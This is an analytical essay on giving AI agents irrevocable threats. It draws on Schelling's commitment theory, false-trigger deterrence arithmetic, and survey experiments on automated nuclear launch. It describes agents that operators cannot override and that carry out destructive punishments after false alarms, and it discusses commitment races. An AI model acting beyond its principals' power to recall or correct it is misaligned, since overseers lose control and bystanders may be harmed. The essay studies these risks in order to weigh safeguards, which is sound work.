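# Irrevocably committed AI agents: conflict through error and misperception

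## Irrevocable threats and how error sets them off

An irrevocable commitment binds an agent to a future action that neither it nor its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) can undo. An irrevocable threat is a commitment to punish another party if it does something forbidden, and once it does, nobody on the agent's own side can stop the punishment. Strategists have studied the tactic since the 1950s, mostly in nuclear deterrence, but people also use it in wage talks and house sales. AI agents, software systems that pursue goals with little supervision, give it a new form because a program can act on a standing instruction without anyone's further consent.

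The target of an irrevocable threat believes it because nobody can call it off at the last moment. This credibility makes the threat attractive, but the same inability to stop it creates the danger that the agent will carry it out after a faulty reading, against a rival that is just as tightly bound, or in response to an accident that everyone regrets.

### Why targets doubt a costly threat

In a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) describe a threat as a response rule that hurts both the threatener and the target when carried out. The harm to the threatener gives the target reason to doubt the threat. For example, a union might threaten a long strike over a few cents an hour. If the employer refuses anyway, the strike will cost the union more than the cents are worth, and the employer can work this out beforehand. The threat then has low credibility, meaning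 that the target thinks punishment is unlikely to follow a transgression.

The classic way to make a threat credible, set out in Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is for the threatener to give up its own freedom to relent. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who says he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Going over his limit would now cost him $5,000, and the most he could gain is the surplus on a house bought for just over $16,000, a little under $4,000. The bet makes his stated limit true, and he can show the seller the contract.

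The $5,000 is the buyer's revocation cost, the price of backing out. In an irrevocable commitment, that cost is infinite. Many arrangements that look final have only a finite cost. Schelling pointed out that in his own example, the seller can track down the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

The game of chicken shows the same logic in a starker setting. Two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Suppose driver A's payoffs are these, with B's the mirror image:

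| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0 | −1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1 | −10 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B going straight. For A, going straight is then worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, and swerving is worth −*p*, so A does better by going straight only if *p* is below one in ten. Now suppose B pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window. If A sees this, *p* rises to 1 and A has to swerve.

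A driver who throws out his steering wheel is not certain to win, though the economist John Kay writes that he would be. If A was not looking, his *p* is unchanged and he may well keep going. If A threw out his own wheel a second earlier, both drivers lose 10.

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* is built on the first of these failures. In the film, the Soviet Union has a doomsday machine that automatically starts a worldwide nuclear war if anyone attacks. A character points out that the machine deters nobody if its owners keep it secret (The India Forum, 2025).

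Unlike a driver without a steering wheel, who goes straight whatever happens, a doomsday machine depends on a sensor that could fail. It needs one because a deterrent threat has to be conditional. Schelling insisted that, to deter, a party must commit itself to punish if the other side transgresses and to refrain if it does not. Such a commitment needs a trigger, meaning the condition, as the agent detects it, on which it carries out the threat.

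Schelling's advice on choosing triggers makes mistaken punishment more likely. He argued that a threat is most credible when it leaves as little room as possible for discretion and is tied to visible acts. It may have to punish people for carrying weapons rather than using them, or for being near a crime rather than committing it, because those acts are easier to see and harder to argue about. A guard who applies such a rule to everyone near a crime will sometimes punish a passer-by.

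### Committed agents and flexible agents

A committed agent carries out its threat whenever the trigger fires, whatever the consequences. A flexible agent decides at the time whether carrying out the threat is worth it. It may be bluffing from the start, or it may mean the threat and later change its mind. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, that nations have done both. The target usually cannot tell whether a flexible agent is bluffing or sincere, and both kinds may act the same way when the trigger fires.

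A flexible agent can also claim to be committed. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. A French general, Pierre Gallois, admired this as deterrence, though he could hardly imagine Moscow firing at Washington over Berlin. Schelling added that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles for the purpose. Anyone can say that they no longer control the decision, and a target has more reason to believe it if it can inspect the mechanism.

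Some adversaries that a committed agent would have deterred will call a flexible agent's bluff. In exchange, the flexible agent can check a strange radar echo a second time before acting.

### What could bind an AI agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, counts an actor as committed if reversing course would be impossible or would bring it significant losses. The commitment is irrevocable only if reversing is impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices, of which reputation is the least binding because an agent can always decide to sacrifice it.

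The simplest irrevocable device is a fixed program. A developer writes the rule "if X, then punish", installs it on hardware that accepts no updates, and leaves out any stop command.

A principal can also commit to a threat by delegating it to an agent he cannot recall. Schelling described a negotiator whose instructions cannot be changed, and a messenger sent too far away to be called back in time. The modern equivalent is an AI agent that holds the accounts, credentials or weapons it needs, and whose principal has given up the means of taking them back. Such an agent may still use a good deal of judgement about how to act, but nobody else can overrule it.

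Another way to commit is a self-executing contract, a program on a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. When a data feed reports that the condition holds, the program moves or destroys the money, and no single party can prevent it. This fixes the weakness in Schelling's house example, because there is no third party for the seller to pay off. In each of these cases, the commitment is only as binding as its weakest part, so a developer who keeps a spare set of keys can still back out, whatever it told the target.

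These devices make a threat more believable by replacing a human commander, who might relent, with a fixed program. This works only if the target can verify that the program is what its owner claims. In principle, one agent could do this by reading another's code or running a copy of it on test cases. Hammond and colleagues think this kind of transparency could build trust, but they note that reading code has not yet found practical applications.

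Making a threat irrevocable stops people from relenting, but it also stops them from correcting a mistake. Suppose a sensor reports an attack at noon, and five minutes later the operators find that it was broken. A flexible agent that has not yet acted stands down, but a committed agent that the false report has already triggered goes ahead with its threat. The harder its makers made the commitment to undo, the less the operators can do to stop it.

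### Three routes to an unwanted execution

In Schelling's account, a fully binding threat should do almost no harm to the side that makes it. "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment," he wrote in 1956. He added in a footnote that no threat is too large for deterrence unless its size makes it unbelievable, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Ten years later he still said that a government would not be crazy to arrange things so that it had to carry out a catastrophic threat, provided the adversary understood the consequences and had control over itself.

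Both conditions concern the target, but the argument also depends on the threatener detecting transgressions correctly, which a real machine won't always do. If a trigger fires falsely on one day in a thousand, even a threat that deters perfectly will be carried out about once every three years, so the size of the threat matters a great deal.

An unwanted execution occurs when a threat is carried out even though, at that moment, no party wants it to be. Any failed threat can lead to one. Schelling noted that once the target has transgressed, the threat can no longer deter and both sides would like to undo the commitment, but they may be unable to cooperate in undoing it because each way out favours one of them. A well-informed target that believes the threat will seldom choose to cause an unwanted execution, but error can cause one in three ways without anyone choosing it.

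A false trigger occurs when the agent detects a transgression that did not happen. Hammond and colleagues describe a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. They report that the operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. This was air defence rather than a deterrent threat, and if the system had been irrevocable, the operators could not have overridden it at all.

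**Incompatible commitments** arise when two or more agents bind themselves to positions that they cannot all honour without conflict. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller bargaining over a house by post, in a culture where an oath is absolutely binding from the moment it is signed. The buyer signs an oath to pay no more than $16,000. Before it reaches the seller, the seller signs one to accept no less than $19,000. The sale is now impossible, even though neither misread anything and both would have preferred a price in between. If the two sides had committed to threats instead, each may have to punish the other.

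A forbidden act can set off an irrevocable threat even if nobody in authority intended the act. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring "a full retaliatory response". Schelling noted that the Soviet leaders might not have fully premeditated such a launch, and he judged that merely announcing the policy must have made it somewhat more likely that a single explosion would start a full-scale nuclear war. If a local crew had fired without orders, the United States would have detected the launch correctly, and both governments would have been appalled. Kennedy could still have chosen not to retaliate, but an AI agent irrevocably committed to the same policy could not.

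Better sensors help only with the first route. Better eyesight would not have helped the seller in the crossed letters, and a perfect radar would have correctly detected the Cuban launch.

### "Rigidity and Mistaken Commitments"

In a short passage on these dangers for AI agents, Hammond and colleagues accept that threats can be desirable when they deter socially harmful behaviour. But they object that making threats through AI agents effectively removes the human from the loop, which could be disastrous when the stakes are high. Their example is a false positive in a nuclear submarine's warning system. They also worry that irresponsible actors would gain the power to make disproportionate or mistaken commitments.

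According to the passage, a commitment of this kind may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, so anyone who wants to be believed has a reason to hand the decision to a machine. Other actors can do the same, and their commitments may be incompatible with the first, which may lead to open conflict or to a "commitment race" in which each tries to bind itself before the others do. In a large network, a few agents could set off a cascade of commitments that does far more damage than the original dispute.

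This argument describes mechanisms and includes no estimate of how often they would operate. Its cases are the 2003 shooting and Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation if the leadership was incapacitated. Neither involved anything like a present-day AI agent. Hammond and colleagues say that agents with commitment powers are not yet widespread, and they call for preliminary studies of the risks and benefits. They also hold that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully.

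Their first recommendation, to keep humans in the loop in high-stakes settings, conflicts with their own point about credibility, because if a human can stop the punishment, the target can count on that human to do so. How much this safeguard reduces credibility, and how many mistaken punishments it prevents, will differ from case to case.

Anyone deciding whether to give an AI agent an irrevocable threat should therefore first weigh the transgressions it would deter against the errors it would punish, and then ask how much more believable automation would make the threat. Next, they should examine the trigger and how often it would give false alarms. They should then consider what other agents have already committed to, how much those agents would secretly bear rather than concede, and whether they would retaliate if punished by mistake. Safeguards such as escape clauses, milder punishments,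 hotlines and override channels are worth designing only after these steps, and the whole system should be tested with false triggers and rival commitments. Whether the threat is justified should be decided last, because it depends on the results of all the earlier steps.

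## Calculating whether an irrevocable threat is worth its errors

Whether an irrevocable threat is worth making depends on two comparisons. The target weighs what it would gain by transgressing against the extra punishment it would then expect. The threatener weighs the transgressions it expects to prevent against the harm from the punishments it expects to carry out. False triggers make both comparisons less favorable to the threatener.

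### The target's choice

Let *d* be the chance that the agent carries out its threat after a real transgression, *f* the chance that it does so without one, and *L* the target's loss from an execution. A target that transgresses gains some amount *g* and expects to lose *d* × *L*. A target that complies gains nothing and still expects to lose *f* × *L*. It therefore complies if

*g* ≤ (*d* − *f*) × *L*

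The right-hand side is the deterrence margin, the extra punishment that the target expects for transgressing rather than complying. Suppose *L* is 100 and the agent punishes 95% of real transgressions. With no false triggers, the margin is 95, and the target forgoes any gain smaller than that. If the agent also punishes a compliant target one time in ten, the margin shrinks to 85, because the target now expects a loss of 10 even if it complies. If *f* equals *d*, complying does not reduce the target's expected punishment, and no increase in *L* will deter it.

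Economists of law have used the same inequality since a 1986 paper by I. P. L. Png on judicial error. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, illustrate his result with a $50 fine. If courts convict half of all offenders, an offender expects to pay $25, and anyone who would gain less than that from the offense stays honest. If courts also convict a tenth of innocent people, an honest person expects to pay $5, so the threshold falls to $20. At the margin, convicting one more innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more offender.

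Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that this holds only when the court is wrong about what happened, as with a faulty speed gun. If the police misread a number plate, the court is wrong about who did it. A driver risks getting a stranger's ticket whether or not he speeds, so that risk doesn't affect his choice. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that every such mistake also lets a real offender go. In their example, these mistakes cut the chance of rightly convicting an offender from 0.5 to 0.4, which brings the threshold back down to $20.

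An AI agent makes Lando's kind of mistake when it blames its target for a third party's attack. His argument requires that an offender can be punished twice, once for his own act and once for the stranger's. A driver can pay two fines, but an agent that wipes all of a rival's servers cannot do it twice. Suppose the agent detects 95% of the target's own attacks and has a 10% chance of blaming the target for somebody else's. The false blame raises *f* from 0 to 0.10, but it raises *d* only from 0.95 to 0.955, because it changes the outcome only for the 5% of attackers who would otherwise have escaped. The margin between them falls from 95 to 85.5 percentage points. Garoupa and Rizzolli note that Lando's result never holds if the second punishment applies only to those who escaped the first.

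Lando's better point is that moderate error can increase compliance when targets can choose how careful to be, though the extra caution burdens them. A driver who distrusts the speed gun can drive well below the limit, and a state that distrusts its neighbour's air defences can keep its aircraft fifty kilometres from the border instead of five. This stops working when the errors are so large that being careful hardly affects the reading.

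A later paper, *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* (2015), adds that courts are less likely to try people who have acted lawfully, so the innocent run little risk of a wrongful conviction. This is much less reassuring for an agent that monitors a sensor feed around the clock, because it judges a compliant target again with every reading.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested both kinds of error on 192 students in Milan. In the main version of their game, a student started with €10 and could steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves who were caught paid a €10 fine but kept the loot. In a first study of 48 students, 29.2% stole when punishment was always correct. When half the thieves escaped, 81.3% stole. When every thief was fined but half the honest students were fined too, 86.5% stole. Because the fine equalled the loot, any error made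 theft profitable on average. The results therefore confirm that errors increase theft, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a 1% or 2% error rate.

A second study, with 144 different students, found a wider gap between the effects of the two errors. When half the thieves escaped, 75.0% of students stole, compared with 91.7% when half the honest students were fined. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the gap to risk aversion, since a wrongful fine takes the last €10 from someone who has stolen nothing, while a thief who escapes goes from €10 to €20. The gap disappeared when they changed the starting sums to remove this difference. A target that could barely survive the punishment will likewise care more about being punished by mistake than about its chances of escaping punishment.

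Human judges also soften their own errors. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that American defendants who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicts, which fits a model in which unsure judges convict but punish less. A program with one fixed punishment imposes it in full even in doubtful cases. Paying compensation afterwards also helps. Fon and Schäfer (2007), in *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction*, conclude that it deters some people from crime. An agent's principal could return money seized by mistake, but could not return a destroyed power station.

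### The threatener's choice

Let *V* be the threatener's loss from a transgression and *K* its cost of carrying out the threat. The target complies in a share *s*₀ of periods when it faces a flexible agent and *s*₁ when it faces a committed one. A flexible agent that never carries out its threat loses, per period,

(1 − *s*₀)*V*

and a committed agent loses

(1 − *s*₁)(*V* + *dK*) + *s*₁*fK*

The first part of the second expression covers the transgressions that still happen, each of which now costs *V* and usually an execution on top. The second part covers executions against a target that complied. Commitment pays if the second expression is smaller than the first. (A flexible agent might sometimes punish, but only when it thought that worthwhile, so if it judges well it loses no more than the first expression.)

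For illustration, suppose that each period is one year, that *V* = 10, *K* = *L* = 100 and *d* = 0.95, and that the target complies with a flexible agent in 60% of years. These values are not estimates for any real agent. Over a century, the flexible agent suffers 40 transgressions and loses 10 from each, for a total loss of 400, or 4 a year.

Now suppose commitment raises compliance to 98%, leaving two transgressions a century. They cause a direct loss of 20 and lead on average to 1.9 executions, each a loss of 100, for a total of 210. This is 190 less than the flexible agent loses. Each false execution adds a loss of 100, so the committed agent does better only if it averages fewer than 1.9 false executions in 98 compliant years, which requires *f* to be below about 1.9% a year.

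If commitment raises compliance only to 95%, five transgressions a century remain. The committed agent loses 50 directly from these and 475 from executing its threats. The total of 525 is more than the flexible agent loses, so commitment is never worthwhile at that compliance rate, even with a perfect trigger.

| Compliance with the committed agent (*s*₁) | Yearly loss if *f* = 0 | Commitment pays while *f* is below |
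|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 1.05 | 3.0% |
| 98% | 2.10 | 1.9% |
| 97% | 3.15 | 0.9% |
| 96% | 4.20 | never pays |
| 95% | 5.25 | never pays |

A threat can cut transgressions from 40% of years to 5% and still lose money, because each remaining transgression costs the committed agent 105, compared with 10 for the flexible agent. Commitment therefore saves money only if it eliminates more than nine transgressions in ten. In general, the share of transgressions that remains must be smaller than *V* / (*V* + *dK*), so the more an execution hurts the threatener, the closer to perfect its deterrence must be. In this example, 12.5% of transgressions remain, which is three percentage points above the threshold of about 9.5%. How far automation raises compliance is an empirical question.

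The 1.9% limit favors the committed agent because it assumes compliance stays at 98% as *f* rises. False triggers shrink the deterrence margin, so some targets will stop complying. At *f* = 1.9%, the margin is about 93 instead of 95, which matters only if a target is sometimes tempted by a gain between those figures. If that happens in even one year in a hundred, compliance drops to 97% and the limit on *f* falls by more than half.

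At the 1.9% limit, the agent carries out its threat about once every 26 years, half the time against a target that had done nothing.

Missed transgressions harm the threatener much less than false triggers do. Lowering *d* by one percentage point reduces the margin as much as raising *f* by one. But with compliance at 98%, the extra misses reduce the threatener's yearly losses from carrying out the threat by 0.02, while the extra false triggers increase them by 0.98. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer*, an economics paper on criminal trials, similarly concludes that it is efficient to minimise wrongful convictions, but that it may be best to accept more than the minimum number of wrongful acquittals.

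### Harm that the threatener does not count

The calculation so far leaves out the harm executions do to the target, which is reasonable for a selfish threatener but not for a regulator deciding whether to allow the threat. If the two sides together lose 200 from each execution, two transgressions a century in the 98% case cause losses of 20 directly and 380 through executions, for a total of 400. The flexible agent loses the same amount, so a single false trigger makes commitment worse than flexibility.

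If each execution also does 50 of harm to bystanders, the total is 495 and commitment is not worthwhile even with a perfect trigger. Transgressions can hurt bystanders too, and counting that harm raises *V*, which strengthens the case for commitment. But this will rarely restore the original limit when the punishment is much more destructive than the offence, as it is here. A principal who ignores everyone else's losses will therefore accept some threats that an impartial judge would reject.

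### Using the risk of disaster as pressure

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) writes that a threat larger than necessary is usually superfluous rather than harmful to the threatener, unless larger threats take more resources to make. A smaller threat becomes attractive, however, if the threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, the message may not get through, or the target may already have committed itself. If the only punishment available is enormous, the threatener can scale down the threat by threatening a chance of that punishment.

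In his model, the threatener gains 1 if the target complies, and the target gains 1 if it defies the threat and escapes punishment. Punishment leaves the target with −*X* and the threatener with −*Y*. The target complies if the probability of punishment after defiance, *q*, is above 1/(1 + *X*). If there is a chance *P* that the threat fails anyway, the threatener's expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − *PqY*. If *X* and *Y* are both 9, a threat of certain punishment is worth making only if *P* is below 10%. A threat that carries slightly more than a 10% chance of punishment deters the same rational target, and it is worth making as long as *P* is below about 53%.

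Schelling then treats accidents in the same way. A watchdog that readily bites intruders may also bite people who stay outside the fence, so he sets the chance of accidental punishment at a fixed fraction *a* of *q*. Certain punishment is now worth threatening only if *a* is below 1/(1 + *Y*), or 10% in the example. He leaves the target's side of the calculation unchanged. This is correct for a gun that goes off before the victim can choose whether to obey. For the dog, it overstates the deterrent effect, because people who know that it bites passers-by have less reason to stay outside.

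A designer could apply this to the running example by having the agent carry out its threat only half the times the trigger fires. If compliance stayed at 98%, the trigger could misfire in up to 5.8% of compliant years, three times the earlier limit. But the deterrence margin would halve, so this works only if the target is seldom tempted by gains above about 47.

Some threats cannot be made without risking the harm they threaten. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker understands the demand, but the hitchhiker would not be frightened if the driver only talked about speeding.

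Schelling called the wider tactic "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it is the basis of nuclear brinkmanship. Neither superpower would calmly start an all-out war over a minor dispute, but a crisis puts forces on alert and makes false alarms more dangerous, and each side knows that events may get out of hand. He compared Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily risk of detonation rising as the enemy moved from one to the next. If the threatener wrongly believes that the opponent can stop, a threat that carries a one-in-twenty risk of war still leaves a 95% chance of avoiding it.

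False triggers in an AI agent help the threatener only to the extent that the target can make them go away by complying. Here the risk of an unwanted disaster deters the target because it rises when the target advances and falls when it backs down. A sensor that misfires as often in calm weeks as in a crisis never widens the deterrence margin. If the agent can carry out its threat only once, these misfires raise *f* by more than *d*, and the margin shrinks. If the sensor misfires only on compliant targets, the margin shrinks further.

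*Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (Nalebuff, 1986) and *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) turned brinkmanship into formal theory. Powell modelled a crisis under mutually assured destruction as a sequence of bargaining moves by states with incomplete information. In his *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), each state is uncertain of the other's resolve, meaning how much it will bear rather than concede. In this model, the more resolved state does not always win, and greater resolve can make a state less likely to win and leave it worse off.

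Powell also found that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis, so better information does not always make a confrontation safer. His model concerns states that are unsure of each other's resolve, so the result is not a reason to keep a faulty radar. In a later model, Powell adds a trade-off between military power and risk, and the challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to be the more resolved side. Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis as a two-sided game of chicken played over time.

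All these models assume calculating players. McDermott objects that human emotions bring chance into nuclear bargaining in ways that rational cost-benefit analysis does not predict, and that using nuclear weapons remains a leader's conscious choice. A committed agent removes that choice only on its own side, and the people it threatens may still be frightened or furious.

### What the sum leaves out

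A designer will not know *s*₁ or *f* in advance. For a given *f*, the committed agent's loss is linear in *s*₁, so the designer can account for uncertainty about compliance by using the average. If 98% and 95% seem equally likely, the average is 96.5%, and commitment is worthwhile only if *f* is below about 0.3% a year. Uncertainty about *f* is hard to reduce. Even to be 95% confident that a trigger misfires in fewer than 1.9% of years, a tester would need about 156 years of representative operation without a false alarm, or the equivalent spread over many copies.

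Hammond and colleagues warn that errors which are acceptable in isolation could compound in networks of agents. If twenty copies of an agent guard the same line and each has an independent 0.1% chance of misfiring each year, the chance that at least one misfires is about 2% a year, which exceeds the limit in the 98% case. Copies that share a flaw may all misfire at once.

The yearly sum also treats every year alike. An agent at the 1.9% limit has roughly a one-in-three chance of punishing a compliant target at least once in twenty years, and that target may retaliate or stop complying altogether. Repetition can also hurt the flexible agent, because targets will notice if it never punishes anyone. Suppose compliance with it falls from 60% to 40%, so that its loss rises from 4 to 6 a year. A committed agent with 95% compliance, which could never beat it before, now beats it if *f* is below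 about 0.8%.

Averages mislead most when an execution would ruin the threatener. A threatener can bear a loss of 100 once in 26 years if it survives to benefit from the other 25, but after a nuclear exchange there may be no later years to offset the loss. Even on averages, if *K* is 10,000 instead of 100, commitment must prevent about 99.9% of the transgressions that a flexible agent would suffer. If it prevented all of them, one false trigger every 2,500 years would still cancel the entire benefit.

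## Estimating how much credibility automation adds

Whether an irrevocable threat passes the break-even test depends mostly on how much it raises compliance, from *s*₀ with a flexible agent to *s*₁ with a committed one. There is almost no record of governments using automated nuclear threats to coerce each other, so the closest thing to a measurement comes from survey experiments. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports experiments on British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs). The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance and published the results in the journal *International Organization*. Their preprint, *Out of the Loop* (2025), gives some figures that the journal article omits.

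### The scenario and the three threats

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty duty to defend. Putin then tries to keep NATO out with one of three threats:

- **Ambiguous.** He publicly warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons.
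- **Explicit, under human control.** Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign of either act. Putin will make the final decision.
- **Explicit and automated.** The threat is the same, but Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. A computer, rather than Putin, will make the final decision.

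Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order for both explicit threats and, for the automated threat, that the system was also switched on. The human-controlled threat comes from a flexible agent, while the automated one comes from an agent that is close to committed but not fully, because the scenario doesn't rule out that Putin could switch the system off.

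The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Each read the ambiguous threat and then one of the two explicit threats, chosen at random. The second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people. In October 2024, 117 MPs read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would do so by mistake if NATO did not. They also said how strongly they would support Britain joining NATO in crossing the line.

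### What the public thought

In the first study, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied an ambiguous threat, compared with 56% if the threat explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons. Automation added to this effect, as the average perceived chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did.

Automation also made people less willing to fight. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Overall support for crossing it fell less, from about 47% to 42%, so part of the rise in strong opposition came from people who had not supported crossing.

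The perceived chance of an accidental launch also rose, by over 13 points. Automation therefore raised the perceived risk by about the same amount whether NATO stayed out or intervened, and the deterrence margin, calculated from respondents' average estimates, did not widen.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may still help the threatener, because a frightened target is more likely to back down. As with brinkmanship, this works only if backing down removes the danger, but the survey question was about launches that happen even after NATO has obeyed.

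In the preprint, perceived credibility accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line, another sign that automation did more than make the threat more believable. The rest of the effect may reflect dread of the machine or a general wish to avoid an unpredictable situation.

Schwartz and Horowitz also expected the automated threat to provoke a backlash, with more fear of Russia, more support for military spending and less support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference between the automated and human-controlled threats on any of these. Fear of Russia was already high after any nuclear threat, so it had little room to rise.

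### Removing the computer's final say

In the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz deleted the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision and the matching sentence about Putin. They thought the wording might exaggerate the contrast, since a real system could well include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were somewhat less willing to cross the line, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

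The evidence is too weak to conclude that people back down because the decision is final. A result can be significant in one study and not in another without the two results differing significantly from each other, and Schwartz and Horowitz never compared versions with and without the sentence about the computer's final decision in the same study. The second study does show that people find an automated threat more believable even when they haven't been told that the computer's decision is final.

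### What the MPs thought

The MPs read the milder wording from the second study. The preprint gives their average answers:

| | Ambiguous | Human control | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental use if it does not | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

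Automation barely changed how credible the MPs found the threat. The sample was small, but it was large enough to detect a rise of under four points between the ambiguous threat and the human-controlled one, so it would probably have revealed a gain as large as the public's. The new wording can't fully explain the result either, because the public had responded to the same wording. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, though they add that the average MP is far from an expert.

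The MPs also saw no significant increase in the risk of accidents. If anything, the margin they perceived between defying Russia and obeying it shrank from about 12 points to 11.

Yet the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated (*p* ≈ 0.02), a net change of roughly ten people in a sample of 117. The nine points come from reducing the seven-point scale to support or no support. On that measure, automation accounts for about two-thirds of the 13.3-percentage-point drop in support between the ambiguous threat and the automated one. On the full scale, it accounts for only about a third of the difference (0.18 of 0.56 scale points). Several MPs evidently moved only a short distance on the scale, but enough to go from supporting a strike to not supporting one.

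Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs backed down without finding the threat more believable. One is that an MP might put the chance of nuclear use at 39% in both cases but feel much less sure of that number when a new kind of machine, which nobody can bargain with, is in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving could bring an infinite loss. A politician who reasons this way accepts the limited loss of abandoning Estonia to avoid even an unlikely nuclear war.

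Expected losses alone can't explain this, because an MP who is certain that the chance is 39% faces the same average risk as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 10% or 68%. The explanation works only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds, which is plausible. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, likewise observes that policymakers tend to err on the side of caution when they face conflicting interpretations of Russian nuclear signals and pressure at home.

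The other explanation is that automation gives the target a political excuse to do what it was already inclined to do. An MP who wants to stay out of the war may find it easier to justify this to voters by pointing to an unprecedented doomsday machine than to one more threat from Putin. This would work less well on a company or a criminal gang, which has no voters to face, and it might not work at all on another AI agent.

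Neither explanation has direct evidence. The drop may also be partly due to chance, since the comparable effect in the second public study was not significant.

### From survey answers to a real crisis

The respondents faced no consequences for saying that they would back down or that they would fight. In November 2024, a few weeks after the MPs took part, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter Britain from supporting Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz take the MPs' answers as evidence that such threats do have some effect, but most MPs would not be involved in a government's decision whether to strike.

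Actual behaviour also changes over time. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* argues that Russian nuclear signals held back Western military aid in the first years of the war in Ukraine but had largely stopped doing so by late 2025. Those threats were not automated, so they do not test the experiments' findings, but they show that targets may learn to discount a threat that frightened them at first, which a survey taken on a single day cannot measure.

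A bigger problem is that Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that the system existed and was active. In a real crisis, the threatener would have to prove it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that this would be extremely hard, because a government would not share its source code for fear of exposing a weakness. The government would also have an incentive to bluff, since a fake system would bring the same benefits without the risk of an accidental war. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so rivals have reason to doubt any claim that they have done so.

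Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a target may still consider backing down if it thinks there is a reasonable chance that the system is real. That seems right, but doubt makes the effect smaller. Suppose a target thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is real, and otherwise treats the threat as an ordinary explicit one. The 12.3-point gain among the public then shrinks to about six points. An AI agent might keep more of the gain if the target could inspect its code.

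The experiments also cover only one dispute. Russia has made many nuclear threats and the Soviet Union built a semi-automated launch system, which makes automation look more effective here than it would be elsewhere. Other features weaken the threat, including Britain's own nuclear weapons and NATO's duty to defend Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz think these roughly balance out. Even if they do, nobody has shown that the results apply to a threat to freeze a competitor's assets or shut down its servers. Russia is also the aggressor, and people might respond differently to an agent that was defending something.

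Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and note that many respondents did not change their views. They also stress that their results are not an argument for building such a system.

### Should the United States have a "dead hand"?

A few strategists do want to automate nuclear retaliation, though for a different reason. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that American leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six. An enemy that expected to destroy the president or the communications network before any order went out might be tempted to strike first. Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggest that the president choose responses in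 advance, and that an AI system detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces.

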